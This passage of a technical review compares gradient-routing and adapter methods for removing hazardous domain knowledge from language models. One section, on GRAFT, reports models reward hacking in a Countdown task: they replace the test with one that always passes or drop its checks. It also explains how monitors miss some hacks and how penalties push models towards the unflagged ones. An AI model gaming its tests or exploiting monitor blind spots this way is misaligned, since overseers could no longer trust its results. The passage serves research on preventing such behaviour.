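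Roland and colleagues took one definition-like sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and measured how much the loss on each token rose when the module for that subject was off. In the virology sentence, about the dormant phase of a herpes virus, the loss rose mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". In the nuclear physics sentence, it rose mainly on "fission", "scission" and the abbreviation for a potential energy surface. The loss on grammatical words and ordinary vocabulary hardly changed. When the module was switched back on, the loss on the technical words returned to about the baseline's level.

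GRAM, FT-LoRA and filtering all showed this pattern, so a small average gap can reflect a large gap on a few tokens. Suppose the average loss rises by 0.12, as in the earlier invented example, and the whole rise comes from one token in ten. The loss on those tokens then rises by 1.2, so the model gives each correct technical word only 30% of the probability it gave before. That drop could make a useful answer vague.

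The evidence is thin, though, because Roland and colleagues chose the three sentences to illustrate the effect. The pattern also appeared with MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. MaxEnt mostly hides a capability without erasing it, so a rise concentrated on technical words doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

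Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes. Each model trained on about 20 core tokens per weight, roughly the proportion that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and auxiliary data stayed at 1% of the core. They kept virology in every model, so the forget score here averages Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Five of the seven sizes are enough to show the trend:

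| Weights | Core: filtering | Core: GRAM | Core: FT-LoRA | Forget: filtering | Forget: GRAM | Forget: FT-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 200 million | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.525 |
| 800 million | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.476 |
| 2 billion | 0.969 | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.415 |
| 5 billion | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.942 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.410 |

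Both methods give results close to filtering's, and GRAM's get closer as the models grow. GRAM's forget score was 0.039 above filtering's at 50 million weights and 0.001 above at 5 billion. This is encouraging for GRAM, because a larger core might have learned more of the auxiliary domains despite the routing.

All three forget scores fall as the models grow, which fits Roland and colleagues' suggestion that larger baselines gain more from learning the domain itself. Lisp can't have contributed much to the fall between 800 million and 5 billion weights, because GRAM's score on it was already 0.07. So the average score for cybersecurity and nuclear physics must have fallen from about 0.70 to about 0.60, which matters more for access control than a further fall in Lisp would.

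It is less clear that the trend continues. Filtering's forget score fell by 0.064 between 800 million and 2 billion weights, but only by 0.008 between 2 billion and 5 billion. The two largest sizes had one run each, so the curve may be flattening or the 2-billion-weight run may have come out a little low by chance. Roland and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by searching on ordinary models of up to 400 million weights and extrapolating to larger ones, so neither method was tuned at 5 billion weights. The resulting batches are so large that, by the same arithmetic as before, 250 million tokens of virology provide only about 88 updates for FT-LoRA's adapters at 5 billion weights, compared with 58 at 800 million.

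On virology, which every model kept, the three methods' scores rose from 0.90–0.94 at the smallest size to 0.96–1.02 at 2 billion weights. At 5 billion, FT-LoRA scored 1.05 and GRAM scored 1.51, probably because GRAM's auxiliary factor was too high. Roland and colleagues think better settings would have put GRAM near the other two and slightly raised its core score, and they marked the value they expected with a dotted line on their chart. That value is a guess, so only the measurements up to 2 billion weights support the claim that the methods retain virology equally well.

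At all seven sizes in the table, GRAM has a slightly better core score than FT-LoRA, by 0.009 to 0.020, and FT-LoRA has a lower forget score. Most of these gaps would mean little alone, but if the methods were equal on core, the same one would score better at all seven sizes only about once in 64 tries.

### Where the match is loose

The same difference is much larger on the children's stories, where Roland and colleagues compared more methods than anywhere else:

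| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 |
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.692 |
| FT-Full | 0.874 | 1.029 | 0.722 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 |
| DEMix | 0.248 | 0.183 | 0.257 |

DEMix performs very poorly. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, since each topic's expert has to relearn English from about a forty-eighth of the stories. That explains the retain score but not the core score, because the core expert trained on more than 90% of the data. DEMix can't run two experts at once. If each profile with a retained topic used only that topic's expert, an expert that had never trained on core stories had to predict them in four out of five profiles. The core score of 0.25 would then reflect DEMix's poor fit with this test more than a failure to learn.

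FT-LoRA's core score is 0.10 lower than GRAM's, well outside the error bars, and its forget score is 0.07 lower. FT-LoRA appears to remove more of the excluded topics than GRAM but keep less general ability.

On the stories, FT-LoRA's apparent advantage in removal is doubtful. As with GRAM at an auxiliary spread of 0, a forget score below filtering's probably means that the model predicts all stories worse, including those on excluded topics. Dividing each forget score by the core score roughly corrects for this and gives 0.81 for filtering, 0.82 for GRAM, 0.82 for FT-LoRA and 0.83 for FT-Full, so FT-LoRA's advantage disappears.

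On the real data, some of the difference survives the same correction. At 800 million weights the corrected scores are 0.53 for filtering, 0.54 for FT-LoRA and 0.57 for GRAM, which suggests that GRAM's core does learn a little of the excluded domains. A comparison at 200 million weights, with heterogeneous accumulation and no oversampling for either method, shows a larger gap:

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
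|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

These are single runs, but their core and forget scores agree with those from the other experiments. Dividing forget by core gives 0.70 for GRAM and 0.65 for FT-LoRA. The retain scores are less consistent across experiments. GRAM leads FT-LoRA by 0.21 here and by 0.02 on the stories, but trails by 0.01 at 800 million weights.

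The trade-off between GRAM and FT-LoRA depends partly on settings. In Roland and colleagues' sweep on the stories, GRAM with an auxiliary spread of 0 matched FT-LoRA's forget score of 0.69. GRAM's core score of 0.90 was still higher than FT-LoRA's, but its retain score of 0.88 was lower. A developer can therefore use GRAM to remove capabilities almost as thoroughly as with FT-LoRA, but with somewhat worse performance on the retained domains.

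### Why FT-LoRA loses general ability on the stories

One likely reason for FT-LoRA's low core score is that training the adapters left fewer steps for training the core. This is an inference from the settings, and Roland and colleagues don't propose it. On the stories, the adapter phase takes about a quarter of all steps, leaving 75% for the core. The baseline spends about 92% of its steps on core stories (44 of the 48 topics), so FT-LoRA's core trains on only 82% as much core text, which is close to its core score of 0.84. At 800 million weights, the adapter phase takes about 2.5% of the steps, and the gap between FT-LoRA and GRAM nearly disappears.

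The explanation fits those two results but is harder to reconcile with two others. More rehearsal makes the adapter phase longer and pre-training shorter, so it should lower the core score. But when Roland and colleagues varied the rehearsal ratio on the stories, the core score rose with more rehearsal, from 0.82 to 0.90. This may be because four of the five profiles have an adapter switched on, and an adapter trained with little rehearsal makes predictions on general stories worse. More rehearsal would then raise the score by more than the shorter pre-training lowers it.

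Shorter pre-training also does not easily explain the 200-million-weight comparison. Auxiliary data was 1% of the core there, so with the usual ratio of 1 the adapter phase took only about 2% of the steps, yet FT-LoRA's core score was 0.05 below GRAM's. Some of that gap may arise because GRAM's core learns from auxiliary text and FT-LoRA's core does not. On the stories, blocking this learning lowered GRAM's core score from about 0.94 to 0.90, which is about 0.04 of the 0.10 gap between the methods. Shorter pre-training is therefore probably one cause of the gap on the stories, but not the only one. Scoring the story models with every adapter off would show how much of the loss is in the frozen core and how much comes from the adapters.

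### The conditions behind the match

The close match at 800 million weights comes from a narrow set of conditions. The auxiliary domains made up 1% of the data, and FT-LoRA trained on most of them for a single pass. Every batch had a correct label, each profile had at most one module on, and the only measure was loss. Roland and colleagues say they didn't test meaningfully different settings, so they can't tell whether the methods are similar in general or only in this case. GRAM did better than FT-LoRA both when they switched on several modules together and when they removed half of the labels.

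The settings also helped to produce the match. Roland and colleagues oversampled GRAM's virology batches threefold to bring its retain scores close to filtering's, while FT-LoRA sampled them at the natural rate. A developer can therefore tune both methods to similar retain scores, but this doesn't show that the methods learn equally well from the same text.

Roland and colleagues report that separating, ordering and mixing the data made little difference in their setting. They had expected the timing of the auxiliary data to matter more, because earlier research found that adding a domain in a later stage damages what a model already knows, and that mixing it in from the start avoids the damage. By that reasoning, FT-LoRA should have had a clearly weaker core. They expect the methods to diverge with more auxiliary data, repeated passes or other profiles.

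Three features of the design may explain why timing had so little effect. FT-LoRA freezes the core, so late training can't overwrite it. Each domain is only 0.25% of the data, so postponing its training barely changes the rest of the run. Most of the auxiliary text is English scientific prose, which the core already predicts fairly well.

### Does it matter when a model meets a domain?

Order has large effects when the specialised domain is large and nothing is frozen. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, in different arrangements. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

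| Arrangement | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics last | 36.6% | 29.5% |
| Mathematics first | 0.8% | 31.8% |
| Mixed throughout | 27.7% | 31.4% |
| Mixed, with mathematics errors counted double | 38.6% | 32.3% |

The model that learned mathematics first forgot almost all of it. Leaving mathematics until last gave a much better GSM8K score than plain mixing, which favours late training of the kind FT-LoRA uses. But the model in the last row, trained on the same text as the plain mixture, scored higher on both tests than the models trained in either order. How strongly a domain influences the updates can therefore matter more than when the model trains on it. GRAM's oversampling also changes this influence, which is another reason not to attribute its retain scores to early training alone.

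In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) found a similar recency effect with invented biographies. Models trained on the records in chronological order did well on the latest years and poorly on earlier ones, while models trained on them in random order did reasonably well on every year.

A late start can also make a domain harder to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of the run and mostly on English for the second. All of them ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start. Replacing 30% of all updates with updates on a small sample of the English data, beginning in the first half, reduced the damage in every combination they tried at 1 billion weights.

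FT-LoRA can't use that remedy, because its core must not learn from virology text. GRAM gives the model early exposure and directs much of the learning into weights that the developer can delete. If late learning is a real handicap at larger scale, this early exposure is the strongest argument for GRAM. But Harwani and Zheng's second domain took up half the run and was often in a different language from the first, so their result is weak evidence about training on 40 million tokens of English papers.

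Results are more mixed in studies with smaller domains. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) used 300 million tokens each of chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. It compared models that saw the domain only in fine-tuning with models that also saw it throughout pre-training, as up to 5% of the tokens. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry and 2.0% for music. For music, a model with early exposure needed 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens to match the loss that the late-only model reached after 200 billion. Rehearsal during fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

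Early exposure helped most for domains far from ordinary web text. The benefit also depended on the amount of domain text. With only 30 million tokens of music, early exposure still helped in runs of 40 billion tokens, but in much longer runs the model saw the same text so often that it began to memorise it. In those runs, adding the music in the last tenth of pre-training worked better. Virology in the 800-million-weight comparison had about 40 million tokens in a run of 16 billion, which is closer to the short runs. But the models with early exposure also got the full fine-tuning afterwards, whereas GRAM has no separate late stage.

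*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) tested more directly when to start adding specialised data, with starting points from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pre-training. For code, starting early gave the largest gains. A higher share of code couldn't make up for a late start, because high shares became harmful late in training.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the choice between GRAM and FT-LoRA, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained a model with 135 million weights for exactly one pass over 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music data, and varied how the data was split between pre-training and a final stage. Saving all of it for the final stage gave the lowest loss on music. When they repeated the data in the final stage until the model stopped improving, early exposure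 made almost no difference to that loss.

Both results agree with the 800-million-weight comparison, in which training late was no disadvantage on the retained domains. They also agree with FT-Full's retain score of 1.03 on the stories, the best of any method there. They don't agree with the 200-million-weight run, in which GRAM led by 0.21. This may be because that run used adapters, whereas Feng and colleagues updated all the weights.

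Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on chemistry and tested them on music again. Models that had seen some of the music during pre-training now did better, even if they had done no better before the chemistry training. A biosecurity laboratory might well fine-tune its version on its own data, and a virology module trained from the start might then keep more of its capability than an adapter added afterwards. Nobody has tested this with either method. The scores in the 800-million-weight comparison can't show whether it is true, because Roland and colleagues measured the retained domains only once, at the end of training.

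## Does the shape of the module matter, or the way it is trained?

GRAM's modules are small MLPs that train alongside the core from the start, while FT-LoRA's adapters are low-rank corrections that train after the core is finished. A difference in the two methods' scores could therefore come from either the form of the module or the training. To separate these factors, Roland and colleagues built the two missing combinations. One is GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules, and the other is FT-MLP, which adds small MLPs to a frozen core.

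### The two-by-two test

All four variants had 100 million weights and were trained with the same compute, and each domain's module had a tenth as many weights as the core MLPs. Both GRAM variants used an auxiliary spread of 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2. The other two used one core batch for each auxiliary batch. No variant oversampled any domain, and all used heterogeneous accumulation, which avoids two complications of the 800-million-weight comparison.

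Modules with equal numbers of weights can have very different structures. In a model of this size, a GRAM module adds 256 hidden units to each block. The matching adapters, which have rank 51 by the formula given earlier, add no units but adjust all 2,560 existing ones, along at most 51 directions in each matrix.

The module's shape had little effect. With the same training method, the MLP and LoRA versions scored similarly on the capabilities they kept and those they lost. Changing the training method made a larger difference. Roland and colleagues conclude that performance depends only on the training method, but three runs per variant at one small model size are weak evidence for "only", especially as they published the scores as a bar chart without a table.

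The test helps explain why GRAM beat FT-LoRA by 0.21 on the retained domains at 200 million weights. If the cause was that low-rank adapters learn too little, replacing them with MLPs should have helped, but at 100 million weights it made little difference. The late start, or the small number of updates that a late module gets, now looks like a better explanation than low rank.

GRAM with LoRA adapters is the more surprising hybrid. The matrix under the adapter keeps changing throughout pre-training, and half of the virology batches update it, yet removal still worked about as well as with separate MLPs. In FT-LoRA, by contrast, deleting an adapter restores a matrix that has never trained on virology.

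The "training method" in this test combines timing with a routing rule, though. Timing is whether a module trains during pre-training or afterwards, and the routing rule determines which weights each example can update. GRAM trains its modules during pre-training and lets the core learn from some auxiliary text, while FT-LoRA trains them afterwards and lets the core learn from none. The two-by-two test can't show whether timing or routing matters more.

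### Routing between two adapters on a finished model

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues changed the routing rule while keeping the form and timing fixed. They were trying to prevent reward hacking rather than control access. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit a loophole in the scoring. A developer can use a monitor to flag such attempts, but monitors miss some kinds of hack, and penalising only the flagged ones can teach the model to use the others.

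Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes a finished model and adds two small MLPs to every block:

$$h_{\text{out}}(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)$$

The retain adapter $g_R$ should learn the task, and the forget adapter $g_F$ should learn the hacks. After training, the developer deletes $g_F$. Both adapters are on while the model attempts the main task, and the monitor determines which of them learn:

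| Attempt | Adapters that are on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Forget adapter only, with its gradient doubled |
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| From a separate "anchor" task | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

Ward and colleagues double the gradient from flagged attempts so that the monitor does not act as a hidden penalty. These attempts update one adapter instead of two, so at normal strength, training would push about half as hard towards flagged hacks as towards unflagged ones, and the model would again learn to prefer hacks that the monitor misses. The Adam optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which would cancel much of the doubling, so the researchers estimate that size from the gradients before routing.

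The anchor task serves the same purpose as GRAM's core batches with no module attached. It trains the model in the form the developer will release, so that the retain adapter doesn't rely on the forget adapter.

### What routing changed in Qwen3-8B

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each adapter had 64 hidden units per block, and the two together added about 0.7% to the model's size. The task was Countdown, a game where the player combines given whole numbers to reach a target, using each once. The model had to return two files, a solution and the test that checks it, and it earned full reward if its solution passed the test it returned.

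The model could cheat by editing the test. It could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that each number appears once, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the always-passing test but no cases of the other two hacks. Ward and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on examples that included hacks, so it already hacked in 4.7% of attempts when reinforcement learning began.

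| Version of the model | Share of attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| After training with a penalty for flagged hacks | About 26%, by removing the check on the numbers |
| Both adapters trained without routing, forget adapter deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which share the same base model, kind of adapter and timing. Ward and colleagues deleted an adapter in both. The only difference is that one set of runs used the monitor's flags to route the updates. Without routing, both adapters learned to hack, so the model still hacked often after one was deleted. With routing, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and deleting the forget adapter removed almost all the hacking.

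The model also kept what it had learned about the game. In a version of Countdown where cheating was impossible, GRAFT's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's and about the same as that of the adapters trained without routing. An appendix table gives task performance of 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the base model, a gap of 19 points, so the two gaps may come from slightly different measurements.

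The anchor task can't explain these results. Training on anchors alone did not teach the model to hack, but it improved the solve rate only slightly. GRAFT without anchors did about as well as the full method, with 77.8% task performance and a hack rate of 0.4%. Anchors mattered more in six toy tasks with a model of 135 million weights. Without them, performance after deletion fell to nearly zero on two of the tasks and below the base model's on a third.

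This experiment tested the monitor's blind spots less severely than it might seem, because the hacks that the monitor missed did not become more common during GRAFT's training. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning reward from one hack gains little from finding another. Almost every hack was therefore labeled correctly, so the retain adapter had few hacks to learn from. The result is good evidence for routing when labels are nearly complete, as they were in most of the GRAM experiments.

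Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half of the Countdown prompts allowed cheating. The training prompts for this method include an instruction to cheat, which is left out afterwards, so it needs no extra weights or routing.

### A larger model and a test of timing

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion weights, on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, prompting them to look for shortcuts. GRAFT's model hacked none of the tasks, the original model hacked about 30%, and the model whose adapters had trained without routing hacked about 80%.

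Without that prompt, it was unclear whether routing helped. With most methods, including adapters trained without routing, the model hacked fewer than about 5% of tasks. Those adapters also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

An inoculation adapter, one of the comparison methods in this experiment, uses the same two MLPs but trains them one after the other. The forget adapter first learns from the labelled hacks alone. The developer then freezes it and trains the retain adapter on everything else, with the forget adapter switched on. GRAFT, which trains the two together, did better. This suggests that simultaneous training can help even when both adapters are added to a finished model. However, the result comes from a single run, and the routing rule also differs, because the frozen adapter learns nothing from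 unlabelled hacks.

For access control, GRAFT is limited in the same way as any adapter on a frozen model, because deletion removes only what the later training added. Ward and colleagues also tested the Countdown models on a different set of programming problems. With both adapters on, the models hacked in 39.6% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 9.9%, close to the base model's 11.5%.

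### Why two low-rank adapters might learn the same thing

GRAFT uses MLPs because Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well. This seems to conflict with the two-by-two test, where the module's form hardly mattered. Ward and colleagues give no figures for the LoRA trial, so the size of the difference is unknown. They offer an explanation but present it as a guess.

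The explanation starts from an extreme case, in which each adapter is a full matrix added to the same frozen matrix $W$:

$$y = (W + D_1 + D_2)\,x$$

The output depends only on the sum of the three matrices, so a small change to $D_1$ has exactly the same effect as the same change to $D_2$. If $g_y$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_2} = g_y x^{\top} = G$$

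This holds for every example and for any values of the two matrices. Suppose $D_2$ is the forget adapter and already contains everything the model has learned about hacking. The model then produces a hack that the monitor misses, and plain gradient descent changes some entry of the sum by 0.2. Each matrix contributes 0.1, whatever it learned before. So $D_2$ gets only half of the new learning, and the other half goes into $D_1$, which the developer keeps. The earlier learning in $D_2$ can make $G$ smaller, because the model assigns the hack a higher probability, but it can't change how $G$ is divided between the two matrices.

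LoRA adapters replace each full matrix with a product, $D_i = \gamma B_iA_i$. Both adapters still receive the same $G$, but each multiplies it by its own factors. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives that, for any values of the factors, the gradient is $\gamma GA_i^{\top}$ for $B_i$ and $\gamma B_i^{\top}G$ for $A_i$.

With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent therefore changes the adapter's contribution by approximately

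$$\delta D_i \approx -\eta\gamma^2\left(G A_i^{\top}A_i + B_iB_i^{\top}G\right)$$

The two adapters now change differently because $A_1$ and $B_1$ differ from $A_2$ and $B_2$. At the start, both $B$ matrices are zero, so only the first term remains and each adapter learns from the part of $G$ that lies along its own $r$ random input directions.

How much these parts overlap depends on the rank. For the usual random starting values, the cosine similarity between the two adapters' first updates works out at roughly

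$$\frac{r}{r + d_{\text{in}}}$$

where 1 would mean updates in the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated ones. For rank 128 and an input of 1,600 numbers, as in FT-LoRA's first MLP matrix at 800 million weights, this gives about 0.07. Even at rank 1,600 it gives only 0.5. The extreme case is therefore a poor description of how two ordinary LoRA adapters begin.

They could become more alike later. If $G$ stays roughly constant over the first few steps, $B_i$ becomes a negative multiple of $GA_i^{\top}$. Substituting this into the gradient for $A_i$ shows that $A_i$ then changes in proportion to

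$$A_i\,G^{\top}G$$

Multiplying by $G^{\top}G$ strengthens the input directions in which the gradient is largest. These directions are the same for both adapters, so their $A$ matrices would gradually turn towards them. This fits Ward and colleagues' suspicion that a weaker form of the effect builds up even at low rank, but nobody has measured it. The turn would probably take time, since *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) proves that the starting directions still determine most of the update over a short enough run.

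An adapter's starting values could make the problem worse. *LoRA-GA$^2$* initializes an adapter along the main directions of the gradient instead of random ones. If a developer initialized two adapters this way from the same gradient, both adapters would have the same directions from the first step, whereas routing depends on them having different ones.

### Why separate MLPs differ

An MLP adapter has its own hidden units. If adapter $i$ computes $V_i\,\varphi(U_ix)$, the gradient for $V_i$ is $g_y\,\varphi(U_ix)^{\top}$, as in any MLP layer. Both adapters receive the same signal $g_y$, but their hidden values $\varphi(U_ix)$ differ. When a unit is inactive on a text, its outgoing weights barely change. If the forget adapter has units that respond to hacks and the retain adapter has none, the forget adapter will learn more from the next hack, even if the monitor misses it. Gradient routing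 relies on this effect, called absorption, when some labels are missing.

The contrast with LoRA is smaller than the extreme case suggests. A LoRA adapter has $A_ix$ where the MLP has $\varphi(U_ix)$, so it is much like an MLP adapter without the non-linear function. Its units also respond more to some texts than to others, but they can't stay inactive across a broad range of inputs as a non-linear unit can. There is little direct evidence that GRAFT's MLPs divide their learning in this way. In exploratory runs on the toy tasks, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters.

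### How both results could be right

The two groups' results can plausibly be reconciled if the form of the module matters only when several modules learn from the same examples, but neither group has tested this. Except in their experiment with missing labels, Roland and colleagues train at most one auxiliary module at a time. The virology and nuclear physics modules never learn from the same batch, so shared gradients can't make them alike.

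The core and a module rarely learn from the same text. With auxiliary text at 1% of the data and an auxiliary spread of 0.5, about one batch in 200 updates both, if attached modules don't learn from core batches. In GRAFT, by contrast, every unflagged attempt updates both adapters. Unflagged attempts made up at least six in ten attempts in the Countdown runs and nearly nine in ten recordings in the 32-billion-weight experiment.

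In GRAM, the label almost entirely determines where the model stores what it learns, and a LoRA adapter can store it about as well as an MLP. In GRAFT, where the model stores it depends much more on how the adapters interact, and non-linear units could help with this.

The two studies differ in other ways that could also explain the conflict. One confined knowledge of a subject in models with 100 million weights, and the other mostly confined a habit in much larger models. GRAM's core also keeps training, while GRAFT's base model is frozen. Training GRAM with LoRA modules on data with half of the labels removed could test the reconciliation and would take fairly little compute. In that setting, all the modules learn from unlabelled batches, so LoRA should separate the domains less well than MLPs do. Roland and colleagues have run this experiment only with MLPs.

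### Combining routing with adapters

Routing and adapters are separate choices, although comparing GRAM with FT-LoRA makes them look like alternatives. Cloud and colleagues' definition of gradient routing doesn't depend on what form the updated part of the network takes or when the developer adds it. GRAM with LoRA modules combines routing and adapters during pre-training, and GRAFT combines them afterwards.

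A developer could therefore pre-train a core on filtered data, freeze it, and then train several MLP modules on it at once, using labels to route each update to the right module. Deleting all the modules would leave the original core, which never trained on the labelled virology text, as in FT-LoRA. Training the modules together might also help them sort unlabelled text, as long as that text stayed out of the core's training. GRAFT shows that this kind of routing can work on a frozen model with billions of weights, but nobody has tried it with virology or the other domains in the GRAM experiments.

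## What happens when several modules are switched on together?

Nearly all the results so far come from models with at most one module on. A government laboratory that studies both pathogens and attacks on hospital computers would need both the virology and cybersecurity modules on. With four modules, eleven of the sixteen profiles have at least two on. If modules combine freely, one training run provides all sixteen profiles, whereas filtering would need sixteen runs. Each extra module doubles the number of profiles, so twenty modules would give over a million. No developer could test them one by one, so a developer would need good reason to expect that modules combine well in general before offering them all.

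### The test with all four modules on

Roland and colleagues compared the trained 800-million-weight models with only the virology module on and with all four modules on. GRAM's virology performance was about the same in both cases, which surprised them because GRAM had never trained with more than one module on. Each of its MLP layers had used at most 7,040 hidden units during training, but had 8,960 with all four modules on. With FT-LoRA, adding up all four sets of adapters lowered performance in every category, including the core data.

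The scores with all four modules on appear only in a bar chart, so the exact size of FT-LoRA's loss is unclear. With the virology module alone, the compute ratios are about 0.98 for GRAM and 0.95 for FT-LoRA, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from combining modules. "Every category" presumably means compared with each adapter alone, since FT-LoRA scored only 0.10 on Lisp without the Lisp adapter, and switching that adapter on can hardly have lowered the score.

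Of the eleven profiles that combine modules, only the one with all four on has published scores. If four modules work together, two or three probably do as well. More seriously, this profile excludes nothing, so we can't tell from its scores whether combining modules weakens removal. For example, the virology and nuclear physics modules together might improve predictions of cybersecurity papers more than either does alone. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues call the evidence on combinations preliminary.

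### How separately trained adapters interfere

Each FT-LoRA adapter learns to correct the frozen model with no other adapter present, so the combined correction can be wrong when several are switched on. In an invented example, the frozen model gives 3.0 for one number in a layer's output on a virology text. The best value is 5.0, so the virology adapter has learned to add 2.0. The other three adapters never trained on virology, so nothing controlled their effect on this text. If they add 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, the output with all four adapters on is 6.0 instead of 5.0.

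On a general text, the frozen model again gives 3.0, and the best value is 3.3. All four adapters were trained on general text during rehearsal, and each learned separately to add the missing 0.3.

| | Virology text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Best value | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Frozen model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Virology adapter alone | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Sum of all four adapters | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Average of all four adapters | 3.75 | 3.3 |

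On the virology text, the sum is wrong because of shifts that no training step could have corrected. On the general text, every adapter is right by itself, but the model applies the same correction four times and ends up further off than with no adapters. This kind of double counting could explain why FT-LoRA got worse even on core data. Averaging fixes the error on the general text but removes most of the virology correction. No single weight suits both texts, since the virology text would need two thirds and the general text a quarter.

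The non-linear function inside the MLP layer causes another problem. Suppose a hidden unit is active only when its input is above zero, and the frozen model gives it an input of −1.0. Two adapters each add 0.7. Either one alone raises the input to −0.3, which leaves the unit off, but together they raise it to 0.4 and switch the unit on, which neither adapter did in training. The next block then receives an input that its adapters never trained on, and the errors can build up over 24 blocks. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) locates the conflicts between merged adapters in a network's final layers, which is consistent with this build-up.

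### Why GRAM's modules might combine better

Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why GRAM combines capabilities more reliably and don't know whether the advantage holds outside the conditions they studied. GRAM's training suggests several explanations, but nobody has tested them separately.

One possible explanation is core robustness, which means attaching a random module during some core batches. This trains the core to work with irrelevant modules attached, which could explain why general performance holds up. It is a weaker explanation for virology, because GRAM never trains on virology text with the nuclear physics module attached.

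In FT-LoRA, adding the adapters together still failed on general text, even though rehearsal trains each adapter on it. GRAM may avoid this because its core keeps learning, mostly with no module attached. Each module then has little to add on general text, so the combined shift from four modules is small. In FT-LoRA the core has stopped learning, so each adapter has to learn any further improvement on general text separately, and the sum includes that improvement several times.

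Mutual adaptation could help in a similar way on the auxiliary domains. GRAM's core learns from about half of the auxiliary batches in all four domains, so it can pick up what virology and nuclear physics papers have in common. The model then applies that shared knowledge once, however many modules are on. FT-LoRA's core is frozen, so each adapter has to learn the shared part separately, and adding the adapters together counts it repeatedly. The general scientific papers in the core data should limit this effect, though, because the frozen core has already learned much of what papers share.

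The form of the module might also matter. Switching on GRAM's nuclear physics module doesn't change what the virology module in the same block computes, whereas LoRA adapters all act on the core's hidden units, where they can combine as in the example above. Form made little difference in the two-by-two test, but Roland and colleagues report no scores for that test's hybrids with several modules on.

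Switching on all the modules in those four small models would take little compute and would separate the effect of a module's form from the effect of how it was trained. If GRAM with LoRA adapters combined well and MLPs added to a frozen core combined badly, the modules' form would not be the cause of the difference. Training GRAM once without core robustness and once with an auxiliary spread of 0 would then test the other two explanations.

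### Scaling and merging the adapters

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FT-LoRA, because plain addition is the only way of combining adapters that Roland and colleagues tried. Simply reducing the adapters' strength can prevent much of the damage to general ability. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, combined four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, on the 8-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested skills the model already had, using the GSM8K mathematics problems and the HumanEval programming problems:

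| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Sum at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |

TIES drops the smallest changes in each adapter and resolves cases where adapters push a weight in opposite directions. TIES and halving each recovered the mathematics score and more than half of the loss in programming. But these tests measure core performance, so they don't show how much of each adapter's own skill survived. Halving probably reduces FT-LoRA's skill in virology, since FT-LoRA's score on a domain fell steadily as Roland and colleagues turned that domain's adapter down.

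*Permissioned LLMs* (2025) covers the retained domains, and its setting is the closest to this one: a system with one adapter per domain, where a user's permissions determine which adapters are on. It measures how much more accurate the model is on a domain with the right adapters on than with unrelated ones on. For SimpleQA, a set of factual questions divided into ten subjects, this gain was up to about 0.50 with a single adapter. For users with access to two subjects, the gains on the same Llama model family were:

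| Way of combining two domains | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average the two adapters' outputs | 0.20 |
| Merge their weight matrices | 0.18 |
| Train a new adapter on both domains | 0.59 |

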